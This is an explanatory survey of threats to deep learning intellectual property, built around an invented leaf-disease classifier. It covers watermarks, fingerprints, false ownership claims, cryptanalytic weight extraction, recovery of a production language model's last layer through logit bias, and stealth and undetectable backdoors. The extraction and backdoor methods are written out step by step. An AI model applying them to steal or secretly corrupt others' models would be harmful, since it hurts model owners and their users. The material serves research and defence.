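# Threats to deep learning intellectual property: copying, false ownership claims and covert sabotage by competitors

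## What can be taken or damaged, and at which stage

In deep learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, engineers fit large mathematical functions called neural networks to examples. A finished network, or model, can sort photographs, transcribe speech or write text, and companies sell access to their models or build products around them. Models are worth stealing because they are expensive to make but cheap to copy. A competitor can copy a model or the dataset used to train it without a licence, claim to own a model that someone else built, or secretly make a rival's model worse.

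Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models*, trace research on these threats to 2017, when Uchida and colleagues published the first method for hiding an owner's mark inside a network. Much of the later work concerns such marks and ways to defeat them. Engineers in the field use "intellectual property" loosely, for almost anything that cost its maker money and that a rival would want. A court might not use the phrase the same way.

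### Structure, weights, data and outputs

A neural network computes an output y from an input x using a formula, y = f(x; θ). For an image classifier, x is the list of pixel values in a photograph and y is a list of probabilities, one for each possible label. θ stands for the weights, a list of numbers that may run to millions or billions. The network's structure specifies how many layers it has, how they connect, and which operation each one performs.

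Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly. The computer runs a batch of examples through the network, a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats many thousands of times until the weights stop improving, and the engineers keep the final weights. The correct answers come from the training data, so the quality of the data limits the quality of everything that follows.

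A thief can target a model's structure, weights, training data or outputs, and taking one often reveals part of another. Outputs contain information about the weights. Weights can contain traces of the training data, and *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) points out that this happens especially when engineers have fine-tuned a model on a small, sensitive dataset.

Copying a model is much cheaper than making one. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists what the maker pays for: data that people have to gather and annotate, computing hardware, and staff who know how to design and tune a network. *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) puts the cost of training BERT, a language model of modest size by current standards, at $1.6 million. For GPT-4, a much larger model from OpenAI, Sun and colleagues give $12 million in a footnote, whereas *Securing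 Deep Learning Hardware* cites an estimate of over $100 million for models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. Both figures are passing remarks in surveys about other matters, and they differ about eightfold, so they can be trusted only to show that training costs many millions of dollars.

Once they exist, the weights are an ordinary file. A classifier with 25 million weights, at four bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes, and anyone who can open the file can copy it in seconds. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence*, call stealing "usually costless" compared with training from scratch. This is true of copying a file but less true when a thief can see only the model's answers, because the thief must pay for queries, find inputs to send, and still train a network.

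### One classifier, from photographs to a dispute

Suppose that a firm named Fernhill sells a classifier that looks at a photograph of a leaf and names one of forty crop diseases. Fernhill has a competitor, Marlow. (Both firms are inventions, and so are the figures about them.)

**Data collection.** Fernhill's staff photograph 300,000 leaves and pay plant pathologists to label them. The labelled collection is worth stealing, perhaps more so than any single model, because Marlow could train next year's network on it as well as this year's. Marlow would have to get a copy from a departing employee or a careless contractor, or buy one as a customer. Jiang and colleagues describe thieves who pose as customers of a data or model service, then rebrand the product and resell it. With a copy, Marlow could also claim that its own staff took the photographs. If Fernhill accepts photographs from the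 public, someone at Marlow can sabotage the collection by submitting leaves with the wrong labels. This requires no access to the model, which has not been trained yet.

**Training.** Fernhill's engineers train the model for several weeks, saving half-trained weights as they go. An insider can copy these weights, along with the code and the settings. An insider who can edit labels or code can do more harm, because he damages the model before Fernhill has a healthy version to compare it with. A competitor can also use this stage to prepare a false ownership claim. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) lists the unauthorised insertion of a mark into another party's model among the misuses of ownership marks. If Marlow can get data into the training set, it can plant secret question-and-answer pairs there and later pretend to discover them in the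 finished product.

**Marking and storage.** Before the finished weights go onto a server, Fernhill's engineers watermark the model in case it is stolen. A watermark is a mark that an owner deliberately puts into a model or dataset to recognise copies. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2021) sorts the methods for models into two broad groups. In one, the engineers write a string of bits into the weights by training on the sum of two losses, L₀ + λL_R, where L₀ measures errors on the ordinary task, L_R measures how badly the weights encode the string, and λ sets the balance between them. Reading the string back requires a secret key and the weights themselves.

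The other group of methods uses a trigger set, the inputs and expected outputs that a claimant offers as proof that a model is a copy. Fernhill might take 100 leaf photographs, add a small violet square to each, assign each a disease at random, and train the model to give those answers. To test a suspect model, one accused of being a copy, Fernhill sends it the 100 photographs and counts the matches. An independent model, one trained for the same task without using Fernhill's model, should match 100/40 = 2.5 of the random labels on average, so 95 matches would be very hard to attribute to chance.

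That calculation holds only if Fernhill fixed the labels before anyone looked at the suspect model's answers. *MeMark* (2026) makes the same point about watermarks in general, since a response shows that a model and a key agree but not whether the key existed before the model's release or was made after someone inspected the model.

Fernhill could instead rely on a fingerprint, an identifying trait read from a finished model without changing it. A common method is to find photographs for which the model scores two diseases almost equally. A copy tends to classify these photographs the same way, while an independent model, with different starting weights or training data, has different decision boundaries. Fingerprinting does not reduce the model's accuracy, but anyone who holds the model can read the fingerprint. Sun and colleagues conclude that fingerprints are better suited to a public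 authority comparing models than to a developer trying to prove ownership, and *iSeal* (2025) makes the same criticism of such passive fingerprints.

Recent papers use "fingerprint" in two ways. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) keeps the older distinction, in which watermarks alter the model and fingerprints do not. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) extends "fingerprint" to marks that an owner implants by training. Both papers treat text watermarks separately. These identify text that a model wrote, but do not by themselves show whose model a suspect service is running.

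The weights then sit on a server, and anyone who obtains them and the model's structure has white-box access. He can run the model without limit, study it, and change his copy as he likes. Boenisch names malicious insiders, attacks on the server, and side channels, through which an eavesdropper infers a computation from physical traces such as its timing. All of these let a thief read the model, but to damage the one Fernhill's customers use, he must be able to write to Fernhill's own file. The term "white-box access" tends to hide this difference. *iSeal* assumes that thieves can only read the original model, and concludes from this that they cannot plant their own fingerprints in it.

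**Paid access.** Fernhill opens its service, and customers upload photographs and get back diseases with probabilities. They have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. Marlow opens an account, uploads 50,000 of its own unlabelled leaf photographs, stores the answers, and trains a network on the pairs. Building a copy from a model's answers to queries is called model extraction. Boenisch distinguishes two aims. The thief may want a copy that reproduces even Fernhill's mistakes, or merely one that diagnoses leaves about as well. Recovering the exact weights is a stricter goal than either.

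Marlow's method closely resembles distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Engineers routinely distil their own models, usually to get a smaller, cheaper network from a large one, and the practice is lawful with the owner's permission. Unauthorised copying can involve identical calculations and differs only in lacking that permission, which the weights don't record.

A paying customer can also do damage, if Fernhill retrains on what customers send. Marlow's staff need only report correct diagnoses as wrong.

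**Release of weights.** After two years, Fernhill publishes the weights of an old version for academic use only. Everyone now has lawful white-box access, so copying means breaking the terms of use. Chen and colleagues give the example of an adversary who takes a model its owner opened for research, fine-tunes it by training it briefly on a small dataset, and sells the result. The adversary may also prune the model by deleting weights that contribute little, then fine-tune it to recover lost performance. Marlow could also add its own mark to the public weights, or circulate a slightly damaged version under Fernhill's name.

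Shipping a model inside a phone app is nearly the same as publishing it. According to *THEMIS* (2025), most developers leave such models unprotected, and an adversary can take them with minimal effort. Sun and colleagues report that around 60 per cent of model providers use licences or encryption, but that figure combines two different kinds of protection, because a licence forbids copying but does not make it harder. The owner cannot fix an oversight later because, as *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting* observes, nobody can add a watermark to copies already released.

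Marlow launches a leaf app, and Fernhill's engineers notice that it makes some of the same odd mistakes as their own classifier. Fernhill's classifier is now the alleged victim model, meaning the one whose owner was wronged, and Marlow's is the suspect. Fernhill can probably test the app only by sending queries to Marlow's servers. If Marlow did copy the classifier, it can interfere with the test. Sun and colleagues describe providers who recognise the trigger inputs and change the answers, or who take a vote among several stolen models so that no single watermark survives.

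Fernhill may also be mistaken. *LiteGuard* (2026) warns that an independent model can resemble the victim model by chance on a limited number of test queries. It treats a match as preliminary evidence and notes that a stricter threshold reduces wrongful accusations but misses more real copies. *Robust GNN Watermarking* states more bluntly that passing a test does not by itself establish legal title, copying or infringement.

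A false claim, unlike an honest mistake of this kind, uses fabricated or misleading evidence to assert ownership of an independent model. *SWAP* (2025) defines the attack for soft prompts, which are small sets of learned numbers that steer a larger model. The dishonest developer registers test samples crafted to pass verification on a prompt that someone else developed. In the leaf example, Marlow would choose inputs to which many leaf classifiers respond alike, register them early as a trigger set, and then accuse Fernhill of theft.

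The table sets out the acts by stage, with the access that each one takes in brackets.

| Stage | Copying | False claim | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Duplicate photographs and labels (read access to the dataset) | Pass the collection off as one's own (a copy of the dataset) | Slip in misleading photographs or labels (a way to contribute data) |
| Training | Take code, settings or half-trained weights (read access to the training machines) | Plant a secret trigger set in the model (a way to contribute data) | Corrupt labels, code or settings (write access, or a way to contribute data) |
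| Storage | Copy the weight file (read access, which yields white-box access) | Fit a key to the weights and pretend that it is older (white-box access) | Alter the stored weights (write access to the owner's file) |
| Paid access | Extract the model from its answers (black-box access) | Search for inputs whose answers can pass as a trigger set (black-box access) | Send false corrections (black-box access, and an owner who retrains on them) |
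| Release of weights | Fine-tune, prune or resell against the licence (white-box access, which the release grants) | Add a new mark and publish the model as one's own (white-box access) | Circulate a spoiled version under the owner's name (white-box access and a channel of distribution) |
| Ownership dispute | Hide an existing copy by erasing marks or filtering test queries (control of the suspect model) | Present a fitted or pre-registered trigger set (black-box access to the accused model, perhaps only at the test) | No separate route |

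In every row where a copy is made, the copier only needs to read. Sabotage requires a way to write something, even if only a wrong label, into the owner's data, code, weights or supply of copies. A false claim can require little access, since a claimant who registers his trigger set in advance may never touch the other firm's model until a judge or an arbitrator runs the test.

### How the surveys divide the threats

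The published classifications do not follow this table because most of them begin from the owner's mark. Xue and colleagues sort protection methods by six attributes: whether verification needs the weights, the mechanism of the mark, how much information it carries, whether it proves piracy afterwards or blocks unauthorised use, its function, and the type of model. They rank attacks on these methods in three levels. The weakest are ordinary modifications such as fine-tuning and pruning, followed by attempts to evade or remove the mark. The strongest are "active" attacks, which include forging a second mark, overwriting the first, and pooling several customers' copies to build one without a mark. Summarising other people's experiments in 2020, they judged that existing methods withstood ordinary modifications, partly withstood evasion and removal, and failed against active attacks.

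Chen and colleagues have a narrower purpose. They built DeepJudge, a tool that compares the behaviour of two models on carefully chosen test cases, and they list fine-tuning, pruning and extraction as the threats it should detect. For fine-tuning and pruning, the adversary has the weights and a small dataset, while for extraction he can only query the model for its probabilities. The list is a good guide to copying but doesn't cover datasets, false claims or sabotage.

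Sun and colleagues grade attackers in the most detail, by their data and by their access to models. A strong attacker has enough labelled examples of the right kind to train a good model, a medium attacker has enough examples but no labels, a weak attacker has too few to train or extract a model, and a poor attacker has only examples of another kind. Access ranges from level 0 (the full weights of several models for similar tasks) through level 1 (the full weights of one), level 2 (outputs of some hidden layers) and level 3 (final probabilities) to level 4 (labels only). Marlow, which has unlabelled leaf photographs and a paid account, is a medium attacker at level 3 and can attempt extraction. A student who finds the weight file but has only twenty photographs is a weak attacker at level 1. He can alter his copy but has too little data to extract a model.

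The same survey then divides threats by the step of the protection process they target. Detection and evasion attack the test, removal destroys the mark, and ambiguity casts doubt on the test's result. Sun and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both class extraction as a form of removal, a way to obtain a model that no longer carries its owner's mark. For Fernhill, extraction is the theft itself, but these two surveys treat it mainly as a way to remove the evidence.

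Jiang and colleagues widen the field by treating datasets as property in their own right. They compare ten earlier surveys and credit none with covering dataset protection. This is a little harsh, since Xue and colleagues had named it as future work, and Sun and colleagues had included marks on data among the functions of protection. Still, treating datasets separately makes sense, because a mark on one particular model may never reveal the theft of labelled data.

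The surveys disagree about how to rank the forging of marks. Xue and colleagues put it in their strongest class of attack. Jiang and colleagues, who recognise only two levels, put it in the weaker one, with detection and evasion, and say its purpose is to "confuse ownership". Boenisch ranks it third of five, above detection and suppression but below overwriting and removal. I doubt that they disagree about the facts. Xue and colleagues seem to rank attacks by how aggressively the attacker behaves, and Jiang and colleagues by what happens to the owner's mark, which often survives a forgery.

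All three surveys share a larger limitation. They consider a forger who already holds the owner's model and forges a mark to cast doubt on the owner's claim to it. They do not cover deliberate false claims against an independent model, where nothing has been stolen and the victim is an honest developer. The closest they come is to require low false alarm rates, so that owners do not accuse honest developers by accident. Narrower papers such as *SWAP* address deliberate false accusations.

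Chen and colleagues' survey does not cover sabotage, and Jiang and colleagues use the word for attacks on a watermark. The closest topic in the surveys is integrity verification, the term Xue and colleagues, and later Sun and colleagues, use for checking whether someone has tampered with a model during distribution or while it runs. The owner gives the model a fragile watermark, which breaks at the slightest change to the weights. If Fernhill's engineers can no longer read the mark from the deployed model, someone has altered the file. Xue and colleagues note that the topic had received little attention. The method only detects changes made after the owner marked the model, so if a saboteur has already corrupted the training labels, the check will pass even though the model is damaged.

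The mechanism of sabotage appears in this literature as a defence, in which the person who controls the data covertly ruins the model that someone else trains on it. Jiang and colleagues describe owners who add imperceptible changes to their images so that anyone who trains on them without the secret key gets a very inaccurate model. Sun and colleagues mention the same idea but do not pursue it. Whether this counts as protection or sabotage depends on whether the trainer had a right to the data.

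General security research covers deliberate damage more fully than the literature on intellectual property does. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A summary from the OECD lists availability, integrity and privacy as the properties an attacker may violate, and includes poisoning, the corruption of training data, among the attacks on predictive systems. In slides on the same work, Vassilev explains an availability breakdown as disrupting timely and reliable access to a model, and an integrity violation as causing incorrect output. Most sabotage of Fernhill's classifier would be an integrity violation. However, these headings describe what happens to the system, so they don't distinguish a competitor's sabotage from a vandal's.

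### Competitors and other attackers

The motives that researchers attribute to model thieves are mostly conjecture. Boenisch suggests that a thief wants unlimited use of a model without the cost of preparing one or the fee for each query, or else a base for further attacks. Sun and colleagues add that even an attacker with plenty of labelled data may steal a model to save on computing or to improve their own model by combining it with others. Boenisch notes, however, that someone with enough data to train a good model may have less reason to steal one.

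For competitors, the two views conflict less than they seem to. A firm in the same trade often has the raw material but lacks the expensive part, such as the pathologists' labels or the months of work by which it trails. Marlow has leaves and wants diagnoses, which extraction supplies. It also wants to sell the copy, which would expose it to Fernhill's tests and so gives Marlow a reason to disguise it.

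Sun and colleagues mention that criminals could use leaked generative models to fake faces and videos, or study a leaked face-recognition model to find ways past surveillance. Such criminals don't need to be known as the model's author, so a false ownership claim gains them little unless they can use it to extort a settlement. A state may want a capability for its own agencies, or may want an adversary's system to fail at a chosen moment. Because it doesn't need to sell anything, its copy may never surface. Hobbyists presumably want to run a model at home, take it apart and share it. They can still do the owner a lot of harm, because a model file that one of them posts gives every competitor white-box access.

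An extortionist who sabotages Fernhill's diagnostic classifier has to announce the damage to collect a ransom, but a competitor has to hide it. The competitor profits only if Fernhill's customers blame the wrong diagnoses on poor engineering and switch to another supplier, so the errors must look like those of a mediocre classifier.

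## What has been proved about exact copying and hidden tampering

Researchers have proved that, for some kinds of model, a competitor with a paid account can calculate the model's weights instead of training an imitation. They have also proved that someone who can modify a model can add a fault that the owner's tests will almost certainly miss. These results hold only for models that meet the theorems' assumptions, and commercial models often don't.

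### Solving for the weights of a simple model

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability p. The sum can be recovered from p, since log(p/(1−p)) = w·x + b, where x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights. A customer chooses x and receives p, so each answer gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns, w and b. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that d + 1 suitable queries reveal the whole model.

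Suppose Fernhill also sells a small model that estimates the probability of blight from two measurements, x₁ and x₂. Marlow sends three queries.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | log(p/(1−p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | w₂ = −0.5 |

Marlow can now work out the answer to any other query. For (1, 1), the sum is 0.5, which gives p = 0.6225. The three points must not lie on one line, because then one equation would follow from the other two. If Fernhill rounds its answers to two decimal places, the same three queries give w₁ ≈ 1.99 and w₂ ≈ −0.52, and Marlow needs more queries to average out the error.

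Tramèr and colleagues trained such models on public datasets and extracted them with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, each extraction cost less than ten cents, however much data the owner had used for training. On Amazon's service, they extracted a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They had trained the Amazon models in their own accounts, so the test showed that the service revealed enough information to copy a model, but no outside firm lost anything.

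The guarantee does not hold for a model with a hidden layer, a layer between the inputs and the output. The equations for such a model are non-linear and have no solution formula, so Tramèr and colleagues fitted a copy by gradient descent, which can reach a wrong answer. They used 11,125 queries to copy a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown weights, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96 per cent of test inputs. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, adds that equation solving requires the attacker to know the network's structure.

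### Recovering a network from its bends

A network's outputs may determine its weights without anyone being able to compute those weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) cites two older theorems that bear on this. In 1994 Fefferman proved that, for one class of networks, perfect knowledge of the outputs determines the structure and the weights, apart from trivial rearrangements. In 1993 Blum and Rivest proved that even deciding whether a three-unit network could fit a fixed list of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, a class of problems with no known efficient solution. An attacker who chooses his own queries may avoid that difficulty, and the practical attacks depend on choosing them well.

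These attacks work on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(z, 0). The graph of this output is flat for negative z and slopes upward for positive z, with a bend at z = 0. The function the network computes is therefore made of linear pieces joined at bends, and each bend reveals something about one unit.

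To find a bend, the attacker picks a straight line through the input space and measures the output's slope at both ends of an interval on that line. If the slopes differ, the interval contains at least one bend, and the attacker narrows it by binary search, as *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) describes.

At a bend x he then takes a small step ε in a direction Δ, takes the opposite step, and computes

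[f(x + εΔ) + f(x − εΔ) − 2f(x)] / ε = g·|a·Δ|.

The linear terms cancel, and the remainder depends only on a, the unit's incoming weights, and g, the combined effect of the later layers. For example, if a = (3, −1) and g = 2, a step along the first input gives 6, a step along the second gives 2, and a step along both gives 4. Since 4 is the difference of 6 and 2 rather than their sum, the two weights have opposite signs. The attacker now knows that a is a multiple of (3, −1), but not whether the multiple is positive or negative.

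The size of the multiple doesn't matter, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged. But its sign determines on which side of the bend the unit outputs zero.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended this procedure to networks of any depth. Once the attacker has the first layer, he can compute its outputs and treat the next layer as the first. Deeper layers are harder because some units in the preceding layer output zero at any given bend, which hides the weights attached to them. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes the remedy of collecting several bends of the same unit, each exposing different weights, and merging the results.

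Their largest example was a digit classifier with 100,480 weights and one hidden layer. They recovered it with about 3 million queries in under an hour, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 parts in 100 million on any input. Their deeper examples had only around 4,000 weights or fewer. They assumed that the attacker knows the structure, can send any real numbers as input, and receives the complete output, a single number computed in 64-bit arithmetic. They also assumed that every unit is a ReLU, which they considered the only essential assumption.

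The deeper networks that Carlini and colleagues copied were small because, in the general case, they had to try every combination of the missing signs, and a layer of 256 units has 2²⁵⁶ combinations. Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of units. They nudge the input in a direction that changes one unit's sum a lot and the others' sums little. The change reaches the output if the unit is on the sloping side of its bend, but the unit blocks it on the flat side. Repeating this at 200 points was enough to determine the sign of a unit in most layers. The first and last hidden layers needed other methods.

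They tried this on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights, and found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. The test recovered only the signs, not the weights themselves. According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), earlier work had recovered the weights behind those signs in three layers at most, and one attempt ran for over 36 hours without recovering a fourth. That paper corrected two faults in the method and reached the fourth layer of a network with eight units in each hidden layer.

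The "polynomial" claim also needs qualifying. In their analysis, Canales-Martínez and colleagues assume that both the network and the attacker calculate with infinite precision. They concede that the attack can fail on some networks, for example when a unit's sum almost never changes sign, and compare it to attacks on ciphers that usually work but are not guaranteed to.

Later papers dropped some of the other assumptions. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports recovering networks of up to 100,000 weights in several hours on a single processor core, using only the labels the network outputs and no probabilities. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether label-only attacks scale as well as other researchers claimed.

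Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the need to know the network's structure. Their attacker guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, then three, and tries to recover the next layer under each guess. Once the guess is too high, the recovered weights end in a run of zeros, one for each unit that does not exist. In one test, the quantity used to detect this fell by about seven orders of magnitude at that point, which made the true width clear. The largest network in their main results, trained on images of digits, had two hidden layers of 64 units and about 55,000 weights. One version of the attack took 8.4 million queries and 44 minutes, and another took 13.6 million queries and two and a half hours. In some of the smaller tests, the researchers supplied the correct signs instead of recovering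 them.

By 2026, researchers had recovered complete networks with tens of thousands of weights, and sometimes about a hundred thousand, but Fernhill's leaf classifier has 25 million. It probably contains convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights across a whole picture. In principle these are a special case of the layers described above, but Shen and colleagues list them as future work, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) has only just begun to address them. Fernhill's service accepts ordinary photographs, whose pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so Marlow cannot make the tiny changes that the method requires. Rounded probabilities would make the bends even harder to detect.

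Exact copying is also expensive. At Google's 2016 price, the 8.4 million queries needed to copy a digit classifier would cost about $4,200, though a student could train one in minutes. An approximate copy trained on the model's answers requires none of these conditions and would serve Marlow's customers about as well.

### The last layer of a language model

Large language models violate almost every assumption in this line of work. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists the obstacles. The inputs are tokens (words or fragments of words), which an attacker cannot change by a tiny amount. The units are not ReLUs, the networks contain components that the earlier attacks cannot handle, the outputs have limited precision, and the models are orders of magnitude larger. Carlini and colleagues therefore started at the output and used linear algebra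 to recover only the last layer.

The earlier layers of a language model turn a prompt into a list of h numbers, the hidden state. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to produce one score, or logit, for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. A final step turns the logits into probabilities. The hidden width h is much smaller than l. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, h is 4,096 and l is 32,000.

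Suppose an attacker sends n prompts and makes the resulting logit vectors the columns of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix of the n hidden states, then Q = W·H. Every column of Q is a linear combination of the h columns of W, so Q has rank at most h, however many prompts the attacker sends. The rank equals h if W and H both have rank h, which almost always holds when there are at least h varied prompts.

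A model with a four-token vocabulary and a hidden width of two shows the effect. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). The hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the logits (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, −1). A third prompt with hidden state (2, 3) produces (2, 3, 5, 1), which is twice the first vector plus three times the second. The third vector adds no new direction, so the attacker concludes that the width is two.

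To measure the rank of a large matrix Q, the attacker computes its singular value decomposition, Q = UΣVᵀ. The diagonal matrix Σ lists, in descending order, how strongly Q extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With exact arithmetic, all entries after the first h would be zero, where h is the model's width. Rounding makes them tiny instead, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, the number of significant values stopped growing after 2,048 prompts. The estimate was within one of the true width for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because that model in effect uses only 757 dimensions.

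The same decomposition recovers the layer W up to an unknown invertible h × h matrix G, since the first h columns of UΣ equal W·G. No set of logits can determine G completely, because replacing W with W·G and every hidden state s with G⁻¹s leaves the logits unchanged, as (W·G)(G⁻¹s) = W·s. For LLaMA 7B, W has 131 million entries and G has about 17 million, so most of the information in the layer is recoverable. However, the layer holds only about 2 per cent of the model's weights.

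Real services did not hand out full lists of logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to lift any token into the top five. If y is a returned log-probability, B the bias on token i, and R a reference token without a bias, then

(yᵢ − B) − y_R = zᵢ − z_R,

where z stands for the original logits. The term that makes the probabilities add up to one appears in both answers and cancels. Each query reveals four logits relative to the reference, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Measuring only the width is cheaper, because slightly more than h tokens are enough.

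With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five of its models. Recovering the whole last layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, and revealed widths of 1,024 and 2,048. OpenAI confirmed that the measured widths were correct for all five models. For two versions of GPT-3.5, finding the width cost $200 and $800, and the researchers estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. The paper claims at one point that full recovery succeeded on all five models, but its results table marks this step as not carried out on three of them, to keep the weights secure.

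OpenAI and Google both changed their services in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities does not stop it by itself. If customers can still set biases, an attacker can adjust them until one token just overtakes another, then calculate the gap between their logits from the bias. The best such method needed 3.7 queries per logit, about fifteen times as many as with log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues report that Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently, so a competitor could plausibly have found it too.

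This is still the strongest evidence that exact copying works on commercial language models, though it covers only one layer of models that OpenAI offered in January 2024. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it. The 2025 and 2026 papers on ReLU networks described above do not include attacks on language models. A competitor would learn the hidden width, which gives a rough indication of the model's total size, but could not run a rival service with the stolen layer.

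### A fault that a hidden test set misses

The theorems about tampering concern someone who can change the model. Suppose Fernhill keeps a secret validation set, a list of photographs with the untampered classifier's outputs, and checks the model against it every week. Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, asked whether an insider who has never seen such a list could alter the model without changing its output on any of the photographs.

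The attack treats the network as two parts: an early part, which turns an input into n numbers, and a late part, which turns those numbers into a decision. The n numbers are the coordinates of a point in the latent space. The insider picks a random point there, searches for an input that lands close to it, and keeps that input as his trigger. He then adds a single ReLU to the late part, with weights that point towards the trigger and a constant that keeps its sum below zero everywhere except in a small region around it. For every input outside that region, the new unit outputs exactly zero and the classifier behaves as before. For the trigger, it pushes the decision to any class he chooses.

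The attack fails only if a photograph in the validation set happens to fall inside the region. That is unlikely because, in a space of many dimensions, a randomly chosen direction is nearly perpendicular to any given point. If the insider hits his random point exactly, the probability of failure is at most

M · Γ(n/2) / (2√π · Γ((n+1)/2)) · (1 − s²)^((n−1)/2) / s,

where M is the size of the validation set and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The number s, between 0 and 1, combines the trigger's distance from the centre of the latent space with the tightness of the region around it. For n = 200, M = 2,500 and s = 0.3, the bound comes to about 2 per cent.

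The insider must know an upper limit on M and a radius within which all the validation points lie. He must also be able to find an input that lands very near his chosen point. With the same settings, if he misses by 1 per cent of the point's distance from the centre, the guaranteed success rate is 95.6 per cent. At 5 per cent it falls to 10.5 per cent, and at 10 per cent the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. Another theorem also assumes that the validation points do not bunch together, and still guarantees a success rate of 88.6 per cent when he misses by 10 per cent.

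Tyukin and colleagues' theorem about their "one-neuron attack" covers adding a neuron. Their evidence for overwriting an existing neuron, which leaves the network's structure unchanged, is experimental. Overwriting worked in 17 of 20 trials on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They give no conditions under which a network must contain a neuron that can be overwritten without noticeably changing the network's output.

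The fault is almost too well hidden to be useful to a competitor. Fernhill's validation set is unlikely to trigger it, and the same calculation applies to photographs from Fernhill's customers. With s raised to 0.4 and a perfectly placed trigger, the chance that any of 100,000 independently taken photographs sets off the fault is about 1 in 5,000. Marlow wants customers to notice bad diagnoses, so it would have to submit the trigger itself or publicise it. The theorem does not prove that anyone can make a model broadly worse without changing its validation scores.

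It also does not apply to every kind of check. Tyukin and colleagues note that an owner can compare the file's hash, a short code that changes whenever the file does, with the hash of the clean version. They tested image classifiers much smaller than most commercial models, treated pixels as real numbers, and did not examine how lower numerical precision would affect the attack.

### Backdoors that no efficient test finds

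Like the fragile watermark, a hash helps only if the owner once had a clean version. Suppose Fernhill instead pays a contractor to train the classifier, and the contractor plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the output for inputs carrying a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that the contractor can do this to any model so that no feasible amount of querying will reveal it.

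The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The contractor trains an honest model and adds a step that checks whether the input contains a valid signature, which he can hide in tiny changes to the pixels. The altered model gives the answer he wants if the signature is valid and the honest model's answer otherwise. To find an input on which the altered model differs from the honest one, a tester would have to forge a signature, and the proof assumes that nobody can do this in a realistic time. This result is stronger than Tyukin and colleagues' theorem, which hides the fault only from a list of tests that the owner fixed without regard to the trigger, because here the tester may choose each query after seeing the previous answers.

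The proof covers only black-box access. Fernhill would own the weights and the code, and an engineer who read them might notice machinery for verifying signatures in a leaf classifier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves a separate theorem for white-box access, but only for particular algorithms that learn over random features. These algorithms draw one layer of weights at random, keep it fixed, and train only the later layers. The contractor follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random draw. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Fernhill could inspect the weights, the structure and the training data without being able to tell the model from an honestly trained one.

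Developers usually train every layer of a commercial deep network, so this theorem does not cover such networks. Under its cryptographic assumptions, it does rule out a general test that certifies any classifier as free of backdoors. Testers may still find many particular backdoors, especially those made with cruder methods.

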